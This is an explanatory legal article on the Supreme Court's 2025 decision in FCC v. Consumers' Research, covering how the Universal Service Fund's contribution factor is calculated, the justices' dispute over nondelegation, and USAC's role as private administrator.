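# FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) and the private administration of the Universal Service Fund

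## How the Universal Service Fund is financed and what USAC does

The Universal Service Fund is a U.S. federal program that lowers the price of phone and internet service for poor households, remote areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications carriers must pay into it at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets every three months, and a private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), runs it day to day. Consumers' Research, a consumer-education non-profit, sued with a carrier and several individual customers, arguing that Congress had given too much power to the FCC and that the FCC had given too much to USAC. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the arrangement unconstitutional in 2024. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by a 6–3 vote in *Federal Communications Commission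 v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against the arrangement again, this time finding that the FCC had lacked statutory authority to create USAC.

### From hidden subsidies to an open charge

Congress told the FCC in 1934 to make communications service available, as far as possible, to everyone in the country at a reasonable price. Carriers would not do this on their own. A rural line costs more per customer than an urban one because fewer people share the fixed costs, and businesses will pay more than households or libraries for the same service.

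For decades regulators dealt with the problem by letting carriers charge more than cost for long-distance calls and using the surplus to hold down local rates. Business customers similarly subsidized residential ones, and urban customers subsidized rural ones. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court, took an example from a telecommunications treatise: a large New York City brokerage that made many long-distance calls helped pay for the local phone service of homeowners in Fishkill, a small town up the Hudson. In the 1980s the FCC added some explicit subsidies, including one for high-cost areas funded by a levy on long-distance carriers.

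Subsidies hidden in customers' rates work only if the carrier has a monopoly. Judge Andrew Oldham (2024), relying on an earlier Fifth Circuit decision, explained in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* that a carrier that overcharges city customers to cover its losses elsewhere will lose them to any rival that charges only what the service costs. So when Congress opened the market to competition in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, it needed another source of money. It enacted Section 254 (47 U.S.C. § 254), which requires every carrier that provides interstate telecommunications services to contribute to a fund that the FCC must spend on universal service. The section also sets criteria for what the FCC may subsidise, and much of the lawsuit concerned how tightly those criteria constrain the agency.

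The FCC now runs four programmes with the money:

- Lifeline takes an amount, usually $9.25 a month, off the phone bills of low-income customers.
- High Cost pays carriers to serve rural, island and other expensive areas at costs comparable to those in cities.
- E-Rate discounts communications services for schools and libraries, with larger discounts in rural and low-income areas.
- Rural Health Care helps rural hospitals and clinics buy the connections they need, for telemedicine among other things, at roughly urban rates.

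Carriers may pass the charge on to their customers. Most do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which is why the charge appears as a separate line on phone bills.

### One quarter, step by step

The percentage that carriers owe is the contribution factor. The FCC's method for setting it is in a regulation, 47 C.F.R. § 54.709, and in its simplest form it is one division:

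contribution factor = projected expenses of the fund ÷ projected revenue of the carriers

Expenses are the subsidies plus overhead, and revenue is interstate and international telecommunications revenue from end users. In the Supreme Court's example, if the FCC forecasts that it will need 25% of all carrier revenue in a quarter, a carrier that expects to earn $100 million must contribute $25 million.

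USAC's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026) gives the dates for the quarter that began on 1 October 2026, which show how the procedure runs:

1. USAC estimates what the four programmes and their administration will cost, and must send the figure to the FCC at least 60 days before the quarter starts. It filed on 31 July.
2. Carriers report the revenue they expect to collect, on the FCC's Form 499-Q. Their deadline was 3 August.
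3. USAC adds up the carriers' figures and must send the total to the FCC at least 30 days before the quarter starts, which meant by 1 September. The total covered 3,191 carriers that had filed, plus USAC's own estimates for 199 that had not.
4. The FCC reviews both projections and revises them if it sees a need. Its Office of Managing Director then calculates the factor and publishes it in a notice.
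5. For 14 days the FCC can still change the result. If it does nothing, the factor is "deemed approved", and USAC bills the carriers month by month.

Those two words in the last step later carried a good deal of the argument about who really sets the charge.

Each April, carriers report their actual revenue for the previous year, and USAC adjusts their contributions for any difference from their forecasts. A carrier that forecast too much revenue gets a refund calculated at the average of the year's two lowest contribution factors, while one that forecast too little pays the shortfall at the average of the two highest. Forecasting too high or too low therefore tends to cost the carrier money.

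### The fourth quarter of 2025

In practice the arithmetic is less tidy than the Court's example. In August 2025, according to Judge Edith Brown Clement (2026), in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, USAC projected that the fund would need $2.25 billion for October to December. The FCC's *Proposed Fourth Quarter 2025 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2025) starts from a lower figure, because FCC staff had directed USAC to apply $100 million of unused E-Rate money to that programme's costs. With the offset in place, the requirement looked like this (in millions of dollars):

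| Programme | Subsidies | Administration | Adjustment from earlier periods | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Cost | 1,139.11 | 20.03 | 17.62 | 1,176.76 |
| E-Rate | 528.68 | 22.60 | 0.61 | 551.89 |
| Lifeline | 270.41 | 23.63 | −50.37 | 243.67 |
| Rural Health Care | 171.64 | 9.33 | 0.12 | 181.09 |
| Total | 2,109.84 | 75.59 | −32.02 | 2,153.41 |

The carriers expected revenue of $7.870 billion. Dividing the one total by the other gives 27.4%, but the FCC makes two adjustments to the revenue first. The larger one deals with circularity. Carriers recover the charge from their customers and then report that money as revenue, so a percentage of everything they report would include a charge on the charge. The FCC avoids this by subtracting the whole requirement from projected revenue. It then takes off another 1% for bills that carriers will never pay:

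($7.870473 billion − $2.153410 billion) × 0.99 = $5.659892 billion

$2.153410 billion ÷ $5.659892 billion = 0.380468

Rounded up to the next tenth of a percent, that is 38.1%. Without the $100 million offset the same arithmetic would have produced 40.6%.

A carrier pays less than 38.1% of the revenue it reports, though, because USAC applies a matching discount to each bill. The discount was about 27.5% in that quarter, so a carrier with $100 million of projected revenue owed roughly $27.6 million. Applying the published factor directly to the Court's example would overstate the payment by more than a third. The full 38.1% was the most that a carrier could add to the interstate part of a customer's bill under the fund's name.

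### Why the factor keeps rising

The contribution factor was just over 5% in 2000, according to Oldham, and stayed under 20% until the end of 2018, according to the trade news site Broadband Breakfast. It was 25.2% in the first quarter of 2022, the factor that Consumers' Research challenged at the Supreme Court. USAC's *Contribution Factors* lists 32.6% for the first quarter of 2023, 29.0% for that spring, 36.3% for early 2025 and 38.8% for the summer of 2026. USAC's *Announcements* (2026) gives 42.0% for the last quarter of 2026. The factor for the first quarter of 2027 is 48.3%, the third record in a row, according to Neenan's *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (November 2026).

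Oldham emphasized growth in the fund's spending over any decline in the carrier revenue it can charge. He compared $1.37 billion in 1995 with more than $9 billion by the end of 2021, and blamed part of the growth on waste and fraud, citing several critical audits. The subsidies did grow a great deal, but 1995 is an awkward starting point because it predates Section 254. Much of the support for rural and residential customers then came through higher phone rates for other customers, so it did not appear in any fund.

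The contribution factor rose by almost four percentage points, to 42.0%, between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the fourth quarter of 2026. Over the same period, carriers' projected revenue fell 12%, from $7.87 billion to $6.91 billion, according to FCC and USAC figures. Applying the FCC's formula in reverse gives a requirement of about $2.03 billion, down from $2.15 billion a year earlier, so spending cannot explain the rise.

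The revenue base is shrinking because the charge still falls on traditional telecommunications, which in practice means mostly voice calls. Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (2025) reports that the fund "now focuses much more on supporting broadband than voice services", so shrinking voice revenues are supporting the growing broadband business.

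The contribution factor rises faster than the share of revenue that the fund takes, because the FCC subtracts the requirement from the revenue before dividing. A factor of 48.3% corresponds to a requirement of about 32% of the carriers' reported revenue, which is still a heavy charge and a fast increase from 27% in late 2025.

### What kind of body USAC is

USAC is a subsidiary of the National Exchange Carrier Association. The FCC did not immediately make it the permanent administrator because it was concerned that USAC's parent would lead it to favour local telephone carriers. The FCC resolved this concern in 1998, and USAC has been the permanent administrator since.

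The board has twenty members, who serve three-year terms. One is USAC's chief executive, and each of the others represents a group that pays into the fund or benefits from it. Members of each group nominate candidates for its seat, and the Chair of the FCC chooses. The aim was to keep the company neutral by giving every interest a seat, but this also means that people whose employers gain or lose from the fund oversee the company that runs it. The FCC's *Maximizing Efficiencies in Universal Service Administration* (2026), a set of reform proposals released in August, cites a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that this structure creates the appearance of conflicts of interest. The FCC asked for comments on cutting the board to thirteen members and filling half of it with people who have administrative expertise and no tie to any of these groups.

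Besides preparing the quarterly projections, USAC mainly bills carriers, collects their contributions and distributes the money to beneficiaries. It also handles applications, audits recipients and decides first-round appeals. The FCC's rules bar it from making policy.

USAC now has a smaller role in paying out the fund's money than the usual descriptions suggest. The FCC has moved the money from a private bank account into the US Treasury, where a certifying officer at the FCC must approve every payment, so USAC now prepares the paperwork and recommends payments. USAC still bills and collects the money itself, although one consultant has urged the FCC to take over that work too.

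### The two doctrines and the course of the case

Consumers' Research challenged this arrangement under two constitutional rules. Under the first, the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give its legislative power to anyone else. It may still leave an agency considerable discretion in carrying out a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning guidance on what policy to pursue and where the agency's authority stops.

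The private nondelegation doctrine bars the government from delegating its power to private parties. A private body may advise or assist an agency, but the agency must make the decisions itself and supervise the body's work.

The case began with the 25.2% factor, which the FCC published on 13 December 2021. Consumers' Research and its co-petitioners filed comments asking for 0% instead, arguing that the whole scheme was unconstitutional. The FCC took no action, and on 27 December the factor counted as approved. The petitioners went to the Fifth Circuit, where a three-judge panel rejected both of their arguments in March 2023. The court then reheard the case en banc (before all its active judges) and ruled for Consumers' Research by nine votes to seven in July 2024. Oldham's majority opinion left open whether either transfer of power was unlawful by itself, but held that the two together were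 unconstitutional. By then the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits had rejected the same challenge to other quarters' factors. The FCC asked the Fifth Circuit to treat those defeats as binding on Consumers' Research, but the majority held that it had raised the point too late. The Supreme Court heard argument in March 2025 and reversed on 27 June, with Justices Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissenting. Although the disputed quarter had ended more than three years earlier, the justices decided the case because a factor lasts only three months, too short for any court to finish reviewing it, and the petitioners could expect to face the same kind of charge again.

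Less than three months after losing, Consumers' Research and much the same group of allies asked the FCC for a factor of 0% for the fourth quarter of 2025. On 15 October 2026, a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel, including two judges from the 2024 majority, set aside the 38.1% factor. Clement's opinion rested on the 1945 Government Corporation Control Act, which restricts how federal agencies may set up corporations. It did not decide the new constitutional claims.

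## Whether Congress gave the FCC too much power over the charge

Section 254 does not set the size of the fund or the rate at which carriers contribute. The FCC decides which services to subsidise, and their cost largely determines the charge. In *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025), six Supreme Court justices found that Congress had given the agency enough guidance, and three found that it had not. They disagreed over both what Section 254 means and how much guidance the Constitution requires before an agency may raise money.

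### The intelligible-principle test

The nondelegation doctrine rests on Article I of the Constitution, which gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress. *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (Whittingham, 2025) traces the difficulty of enforcing it to *Wayman v. Southard* (1825). In that case, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Congress must regulate important subjects itself but may let others "fill up the details" of lesser ones. He admitted that nobody had drawn the line between the two exactly.

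The modern test comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the President adjust tariffs to equalise production costs at home and abroad, and the Court upheld the law because it gave him an "intelligible principle" to follow. Kagan explained in *Consumers' Research* that Congress must set the policy and its limits, and must also give standards clear enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed. Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power, so rules that affect the whole economy require more guidance than a definition of "country elevators" for grain.

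The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress let the President ban shipments of petroleum products but gave him no criterion for doing so. In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, it let him approve "codes of fair competition" for trades and industries across the country, with little to guide him beyond general aims such as expanding the economy.

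The Court has upheld some very loose standards. It has let Congress authorize agencies to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health", keep companies from distributing voting power "unfairly or inequitably", set wartime prices that were "generally fair and equitable", and regulate broadcasting in the "public interest". A duty to raise "sufficient" money for universal service does not look unusually vague beside these. But the Court upheld the older phrases only after using the rest of each statute to interpret them, so the outcome here depended heavily on how the rest of Section 254 clarified "sufficient".

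Some lawyers had expected the Court to replace the test. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Gorsuch had called for a stricter one, Chief Justice John Roberts and Thomas had joined him, and Alito had said he was willing to reconsider the existing test. Consumers' Research argued that Section 254 failed even the existing test, and did not ask the Court to replace it. Gorsuch wrote his dissent on the same basis.

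### The Fifth Circuit's doubts

Oldham had "grave concerns" about Section 254 in 2024, though he did not rule on them. "Sufficient" limits nothing, he argued, unless one knows what the money must be sufficient for. Congress described universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" that the FCC defines from time to time. In doing so the FCC must consider how far a service:

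- is essential to education, public health or public safety;
- has attracted a substantial majority of residential customers;
- is being deployed by carriers in public networks;
- is consistent with the public interest.

Congress added six principles, including affordable rates and access in every region. Earlier Fifth Circuit decisions had called these principles "aspirational". The FCC can also add its own principles.

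Oldham did not think the affordability requirement meaningfully limited the charge either. He argued that most people need mobile phones enough to keep them at almost any price, so the FCC could call service affordable with a charge of 25%, 250% or 2,500%. Support for schools and libraries made up more than a third of the amount used to calculate the disputed factor, yet Congress required only that they pay less than other customers, without indicating how much less. He also thought the FCC could collect more than it spent and build up an endowment, because his court had once accepted that "sufficient" support need not equal carriers' actual costs.

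More broadly, he worried that the money does not pass through the regular appropriations process, which is how Congress usually keeps an agency in check, and that the FCC has no special expertise to apply. When the Environmental Protection Agency sets a pollution limit, it uses science to carry out a policy Congress has chosen, but no science can determine how large a subsidy programme should be.

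### Whether a tax needs a number

Consumers' Research mainly argued that the contributions are taxes, and that Congress must set a numeric cap, a fixed rate or something equivalent for any tax that an agency collects. Section 254 sets no such limit, so the group argued that it is unconstitutional regardless of what other guidance it contains.

Oldham had agreed that the contributions are taxes. Carriers do not pay them in return for something they sought, and the money does not fund the regulation of carriers and mostly benefits other people. But he considered himself bound by *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), in which the Supreme Court had refused to apply a stricter test to taxes.

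Kagan thought *Skinner* and *J. W. Hampton* settled the point. Litigants in both cases had asked for a special rule for revenue laws, and the Court had refused, unanimously in *Skinner*. Gorsuch replied that the laws in both cases had set numerical limits. The tariff in *J. W. Hampton* was four cents a pound, which the President could change by no more than 50%, and Congress had capped the pipeline fees in *Skinner* at 105% of the sum it had appropriated. He was right that neither case had tested a charge with no cap or rate. But the *Skinner* Court's rejection of a separate rule for taxes was general and did not rest on the cap.

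Gorsuch denied that he wanted a separate rule for taxes. Under the ordinary test, a greater power needs tighter limits, and he considered taxation one of a government's greatest powers. He looked to history for the right limit and, as far as he could tell, the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate. The first federal income tax, in 1861, was 3% of income above $800, and Congress still sets income tax rates. The exceptions he found were direct taxes on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. In 1798, for instance, Congress set a total of $2 million to be raised rather than a rate. Gorsuch would therefore usually require Congress to set a rate, but might accept a cap.

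Kagan answered that the test requires an intelligible principle, and that a tax rate is only one way to supply one. This part of the dispute is about the Constitution, so the justices could have been divided over it even if they had agreed on what Section 254 means.

A cap requirement would also have endangered other laws. Kagan pointed to three bank regulators:

- The Federal Reserve Board charges the Federal Reserve Banks enough to pay its estimated expenses.
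- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, collects what it considers "necessary or appropriate" to do its job.
- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sets the premiums that banks pay to insure their deposits.

Congress put no number in any of these provisions. Gorsuch answered that they all concern fees. A fee pays for a service the payer receives or a cost the payer imposes, so the service or cost limits the amount. A bank's insurance premium, for example, reflects its risk of failing. Carriers' contributions to the Universal Service Fund instead go to schools, libraries and others.

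Kagan thought the distinction between taxes and fees was too unclear for so much to depend on it. Deposit insurance, for example, protects depositors and the wider public as well as banks. When the justices asked about the Comptroller's charges, the lawyer for Consumers' Research called them "kind of on the line". Carriers benefit from a network that reaches everyone, some of them receive subsidies, and their main trade associations regard the contributions as fees. The FCC had defended the charge as a fee in the Fifth Circuit, but by the Supreme Court argument the government was willing to assume it was a tax.

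Gorsuch has the better argument that the contributions are a tax rather than a fee. Kagan wrote that they resemble banks' payments to the Federal Reserve Board because they too cover the costs of programmes that an agency must run, but by that standard any tax earmarked for a programme would be a fee. It is less clear that this distinction should decide the case. The Board has considerable control over its own expenses, so a charge "sufficient" to cover them may protect the payer little better than Section 254 does.

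Kagan's last objection was that a cap could be useless. Under the challengers' test, a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would pass, while a law with strict limits expressed in words would fail. Gorsuch partly agreed. He doubted that Congress could simply tell the tax authorities to collect $50 trillion in income tax. But he thought even an absurd cap would do some good, because members of Congress would have to vote for it and explain themselves to their constituents. He thought they would never pass one for that reason.

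In applying the nondelegation doctrine, Kagan was concerned with how much policy an agency gets to make, which a very high cap on the charge would not limit. Gorsuch also wanted voters to know which politicians to blame for a tax.

### What the FCC may fund

After rejecting the numerical rule, Kagan considered how much the FCC could raise under Section 254 and what it could spend the money on. She read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling. If you asked a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 boxes of pizza arrived, you would not think he had followed your instructions. The FCC had long taken the same view, and in 2010 it described its task as raising support that was adequate "but no greater than necessary". Under this reading, the FCC could not build up the endowment that had worried Oldham.

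Kagan also found limits on which programmes the FCC can create. Without them, capping the charge at the cost of the programmes would do little to restrain the agency. Congress had specified the beneficiaries, who are people in rural areas and other areas that are expensive to serve, low-income consumers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. It had also restricted the services that the programmes can subsidise. A substantial majority of residential customers must already subscribe to the service, it must be essential to education, public health or public safety, and it must be affordable. Kagan held that each condition is mandatory.

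The affordability condition also restrains the charge. With a large enough subsidy, the FCC could make even a luxury service cheap for its beneficiaries, but the contributions would then make ordinary service too expensive for everyone else. The FCC cannot avoid the conditions by adding principles of its own, because these must be consistent with the rest of the statute. It may replace landlines with newer technology as habits change, but the newer service has to meet the same conditions. The best available answer to Oldham's point about expertise is that Congress had already made the main policy choice, which was to extend to poorer and more remote customers what most people already have.

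Gorsuch accused the majority of rewriting the statute. Congress had told the FCC to "consider the extent to which" a service meets each criterion. Lower courts had long held that an agency given such an instruction must reach a conclusion about each factor but can decide how much weight to give it. The affordability principle is likewise only that services "should" be available at affordable rates. From 1997 until at least 2020, the FCC maintained that it must consider all four criteria but need not find that a service meets each one.

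Kagan replied that the criteria help define which services the FCC may subsidise, so to "consider" them means checking whether a service qualifies. She read the listed principles, including affordability, as binding because the FCC "shall" base its policies on them, even though each one contains a "should". The government's lawyer had told the Court that a service must meet every criterion. Gorsuch noted that the government's written brief had defended balancing the principles against one another.

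Gorsuch's reading of "consider the extent to which" seems more natural, because "extent" suggests a matter of degree, while a service either meets a condition or does not. Kagan relied in large part on the rule that courts should, where possible, read a statute as constitutional. That rule matters most if the statute would be unconstitutional under the looser reading, which she did not decide.

Her reading nevertheless binds the FCC, leaving it less freedom than it had claimed before the case. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a comment on the decision, treats this as an indirect way of enforcing the nondelegation doctrine, in which the Court narrows a law instead of striking it down. Gorsuch warned that this narrower reading could cause trouble for existing programmes. In 2017 the FCC started a multibillion-dollar effort to bring broadband to rural areas, and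 it acknowledged that a substantial majority of residential customers had not yet adopted some of the speeds it was paying for. An opponent could now challenge such spending under the statute, without a constitutional argument.

Whittingham observes that the majority and the dissent applied the same test to different ideas of what Congress had authorised. This explains much of the disagreement, but Gorsuch also argued that Section 254 would fail even on Kagan's reading. In his example, the FCC could decide to provide every American with a mobile phone and a plan, and because nearly everyone uses a mobile phone, nobody could object that too few people subscribe to the service. Kagan's limit on who may benefit seems to rule out that example, but the FCC still decides how generous to be to the groups that Congress named.

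The older cases on vague standards did not persuade Gorsuch either. "Just and reasonable" has a long common-law history in setting the rates of monopolies, and "public interest" can have a concrete meaning when the government licenses publicly owned airwaves. But he thought that when Congress rebuilt the system in 1996, "universal service" lost whatever settled meaning it had. If such phrases were enough for a tax, he argued, Congress could let the Secretary of Education set a "just and reasonable" tax on university endowments to pay for "universal education". Kagan thought the aim had been the same since 1934, and that the 1996 law gave the FCC far more detailed instructions than before.

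### The dispute over growth

Both sides also cited how much the fund had grown. Gorsuch noted that payments rose from about $2.29 billion in 1998 to $8.59 billion in 2024, nearly doubling after inflation. He thought an agency that could double a tax without any change in the law was not working under anything like a cap. Kagan used 1999 as her starting point instead. In inflation-adjusted dollars, the fund charged carriers $7.4 billion that year and $8.4 billion in 2024, an increase of about 14% in 25 years.

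Kagan considered 1998 a misleading baseline because some of the programmes were only getting started. Rural Health Care, for example, did not accept applications until May of that year. Gorsuch replied that he wanted to measure this growth, since the question was how far the FCC had expanded the programmes after Congress acted in 1996.

The two sets of figures suggest that most of the real growth took place between 1998 and 1999. The comparison is rough, because Gorsuch counted money paid out and Kagan counted money charged to carriers, but it weakens the claim that spending kept growing out of control afterwards. The spending record proves little about whether the law is constitutional. An agency can use its power sparingly even if the law places no limits on it, and, as Oldham had pointed out, an agency's self-restraint does not make an invalid delegation valid under Supreme Court precedent.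 Spending could also be expected to grow under a valid law if Congress meant the subsidised services to change with technology.

### The services Kagan set aside

Kagan's Supreme Court opinion defended only part of Section 254. In footnote 9, she declined to decide whether Congress had given the FCC enough guidance in two other provisions, which let it support "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers. Consumers' Research had attacked the contribution system as a whole and made no argument specific to those provisions.

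Gorsuch thought the omission was revealing. He argued that the four criteria Kagan relied on do not apply to these services, so her main limits are missing. The FCC had used the two provisions for years to fund internet access at schools and libraries, and in 2024 it extended support to Wi-Fi hotspots that students and library patrons could use elsewhere. Gorsuch suggested that the FCC could perhaps go on to buy satellite internet equipment for library patrons across the country.

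He invited challengers to try again, either when the case returned to the Fifth Circuit or in a new case, this time against the contributions that pay for these services. He also claimed that the Court had confronted a delegation and "found no way to save it". This overstates a footnote that leaves the question open. A lot of money may be at stake. E-Rate, the programme for schools and libraries, accounted for about a quarter of the fund's requirement from October to December 2025, although some of its spending may not depend on the two provisions.

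### Kavanaugh on presidential power

Justice Brett Kavanaugh had once expressed interest in Gorsuch's stricter approach to delegation. In *Consumers' Research* he joined Kagan's opinion in full and wrote separately to defend the existing test. Kavanaugh argued that the President uses his own executive power when he fills in the details of a law, provided that Congress has given him some guidance. Congress had relied on this from the start, providing in 1789 for pensions to wounded soldiers under whatever regulations the President might direct. Gorsuch answered that pensions, patents and post roads had never been strictly legislative matters the way taxes are.

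Kavanaugh also saw less need for a strict doctrine than before. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, they also presume that Congress has not handed over decisions of great economic and political significance unless it clearly says so. *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means for the Future of the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025), a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog, suggests that these developments are the most likely reason the Court has lost interest in replacing the test. Gorsuch accepted that they help, but they cannot stop Congress from giving power away in plain words.

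Kavanaugh was more concerned about independent agencies, because the President cannot dismiss their heads at will and so no elected official answers for what they decide. He suggested that the Court could either overrule or narrow *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had allowed Congress to protect such officials from dismissal, or apply a stricter nondelegation test to their agencies. Under the stricter test, an independent agency might have to submit its proposed rules to Congress for approval.

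No statutory text restricts the President's power to remove FCC commissioners, and Kavanaugh was inclined to conclude that the FCC is not an independent agency, though many people think of it as one. Oldham had assumed that the commissioners were protected from removal and counted that against Section 254. Kavanaugh wrote that the case would have been "more difficult" if the FCC were independent, but the FCC would still have had five votes without his. Gorsuch objected to anyone in the executive branch, including the President, deciding how much tax to collect, so presidential control of the FCC would not have satisfied him.

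## USAC's role and the Fifth Circuit's double-delegation ruling

Consumers' Research also claimed that the FCC had given its own power to set the charge to USAC. Clear instructions from Congress would not defeat this claim, because it was about who made the decision. Both sides relied on two Supreme Court cases about the coal industry.

### The coal cases

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal companies regulate the rest. If producers of more than two-thirds of the annual tonnage agreed with a majority of mine workers on maximum hours and minimum wages, the agreement bound the whole industry without any federal official's approval. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they would control.

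Congress then passed a new law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this law because the boards worked under the commission's authority and supervision. Kagan relied on these two cases for the rule that private bodies may advise but not decide.

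The constitutional basis for *Carter Coal* is less clear. The Congressional Research Service traces the ruling to the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee, while Oldham presumed it rested on Article I as well. Under due process, the financial interests of USAC's board might have been a problem in themselves. But Consumers' Research relied on Article I, and neither it nor the Fifth Circuit took up the due process argument.

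Oldham drew three conditions from the Supreme Court's cases and later lower-court decisions. Government officials must have the final say, they must actually use it instead of approving whatever the private body submits, and they must supervise that body closely. The second condition came mainly from *Sierra Club v. Lynn* (1974), a case about an environmental statute that the Fifth Circuit had decided and since applied to constitutional claims. Much of the disagreement over USAC was about whether the Constitution imposes this condition.

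### The case that USAC set the charge

Oldham thought the FCC had probably failed. He objected first that USAC's projections could take effect if the FCC stayed silent, without a formal vote. He argued that Congress could not pass a law setting the defence budget at whatever Lockheed Martin wanted unless Congress intervened, and that the FCC likewise had to act before private advice could become law.

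Oldham also found no sign that the FCC checked USAC's work. The agency had no documented process for doing so, and before the lawsuit it had never made a substantive change to USAC's proposed amount. The FCC claimed three changes. One rounded a factor of 0.09044 up to 0.091 because some carriers' computers could not handle five decimal places, and Oldham said the FCC had not initiated the other two. He doubted that the agency could have made a serious change anyway, because the approval process ended only days before the quarter began.

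The people supplying the numbers also had reasons to want a larger fund. USAC based its estimates on information from programme participants, including carriers that receive subsidies. Leaving aside the chief executive, nine of its nineteen directors represented the telecommunications industry. Another seven represented schools, libraries, health care providers and low-income consumers.

The government answered that the FCC's own rules decide who gets a subsidy and how much, so USAC only has to add up the cost. Oldham replied that the money often did not follow the rules. He cited a 2008 report on the High Cost programme, which found that in a single year USAC had made almost $1 billion in payments that were either not due or in the wrong amount. Lifeline relied on more than 2,000 carriers for tasks such as checking whether customers were eligible. Oldham saw no reason to think the FCC would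 notice if a carrier projected and then supplied service costing 25% more than the rules allowed. He added that choosing a policy and deciding how much money to set aside for it are separate decisions, which is why Congress has to appropriate money for programmes it has already created.

This last argument is weak. Congress can choose to give a programme less money than it could use, but USAC forecasts what the programme will cost once the FCC has fixed eligibility and subsidy levels. The improper payments are a more serious problem, because they show that private firms could affect how much the fund spent, and a carrier that breaks the rules without being caught makes everyone else pay more. But this is a failure to enforce the FCC's policy, and federal programmes run entirely by civil servants can have the same problem. Judge Stephen Higginson, dissenting in the Fifth Circuit, called the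 errors and waste concerning but denied that they made the arrangement unconstitutional.

Oldham also objected that Congress had never authorised the FCC to pass the work to a private company. In the Supreme Court cases that had upheld private involvement, Congress had provided for it in the statute. Section 254 refers to "Federal and State mechanisms" for supporting universal service but does not mention USAC. Judge Carl Stewart, who wrote the main dissent, replied that no binding precedent required Congress to name an agency's private helper. Oldham treated the lack of authorisation as part of the constitutional problem, and Consumers' Research later made it a statutory argument in its *Consumers Research Reply Brief* (2026).

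### The FCC's controls over USAC

Kagan looked first at the relationship between the two bodies as the FCC's rules describe it:

- The FCC appoints USAC's board and approves its budget.
- USAC may not make policy, and must follow the FCC's rules, orders and written directives.
- If the statute or the rules are unclear, or do not cover a situation, USAC must ask the FCC what to do.
- Anyone harmed by a USAC decision can ask the FCC to consider the matter afresh.

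She then applied this to the quarterly charge. Totalling the carriers' revenue is just arithmetic. Estimating expenses takes much more work, but the FCC has already set the eligibility criteria, the subsidy formulas and some spending caps, and it decides whether to use the estimate.

Some of the FCC's controls over USAC are stronger than others. Interest groups nominate the candidates for USAC's board, which limits the FCC's choice of whom to appoint. Appeals help a carrier that USAC overcharges or a school that it refuses a discount, but a company that USAC overpays has no reason to appeal.

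The power to give USAC binding instructions matters more, and Stewart had shown that the FCC used it. In 2019, for example, the FCC cited its earlier directions to USAC to collect specific amounts regardless of projected demand that quarter. It had also decided in 2016 that USAC had overcharged Cisco WebEx, and it had returned denials of school and library discounts to USAC for more fact-finding. Oldham's count of changes to the quarterly projections left out this kind of control, and an agency has less need to correct a figure afterwards if it has already told its contractor what to collect.

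Stewart contrasted USAC with the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress had put in charge of thoroughbred racing. The Authority wrote the rules, and the Federal Trade Commission had to approve any that were consistent with the statute. The Fifth Circuit held this arrangement unconstitutional in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black* (2022) because the agency could not write the rules or question their substance. The FCC, by contrast, writes the rules that USAC follows and can replace USAC's projections.

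### "Deemed approved"

The challengers' main evidence that USAC had the final say was the regulation under which the figures are "deemed approved" if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. Kagan replied that the FCC has already reviewed USAC's projections and published the contribution factor before the 14 days begin. The 14 days only give the agency extra time to change its mind, perhaps because of a public comment.

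The regulation's wording does not fully fit this account. As Oldham quoted it, if the FCC does nothing for 14 days after the public notice, the *projections* count as approved, which suggests that nobody had formally approved them before. Still, USAC cannot start the 14 days. An FCC office must first turn the projections into a percentage and publish it, and no carrier owes anything under the new factor until then. Oldham's Lockheed Martin example leaves out this step. A closer comparison would be a company that sends its estimate to a government office, which calculates and publishes the budget, then has two weeks to reconsider.

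The dates in the disputed quarter also support Kagan's view. USAC proposed its amount on 2 November 2021 and the FCC published the factor on 13 December, so the agency had nearly six weeks to examine the expenses. Oldham was right that little time remained after publication, but that was a greater problem for outsiders who wanted to comment on the factor than for the FCC, which had the main figures from early November.

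### Rubber-stamping

Consumers' Research also argued that the FCC's approval was too automatic to count. Kagan replied that it does not matter how often an agency disagrees with its adviser. In *Sunshine Anthracite*, the Court had not considered how often the commission rejected the coal companies' prices. It was enough that a private recommendation could not take effect without the agency's agreement, "regardless of how freely given".

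She said she did not count disagreements because the count is hard to interpret. The FCC might rarely change the projections because it pays no attention, as the challengers believed. Or USAC might show its figures to the FCC informally before filing them, so that the two settle most differences in private. A group of former FCC commissioners told the Court that this happens. Or the FCC's rules might leave USAC so little discretion that there is seldom anything to dispute.

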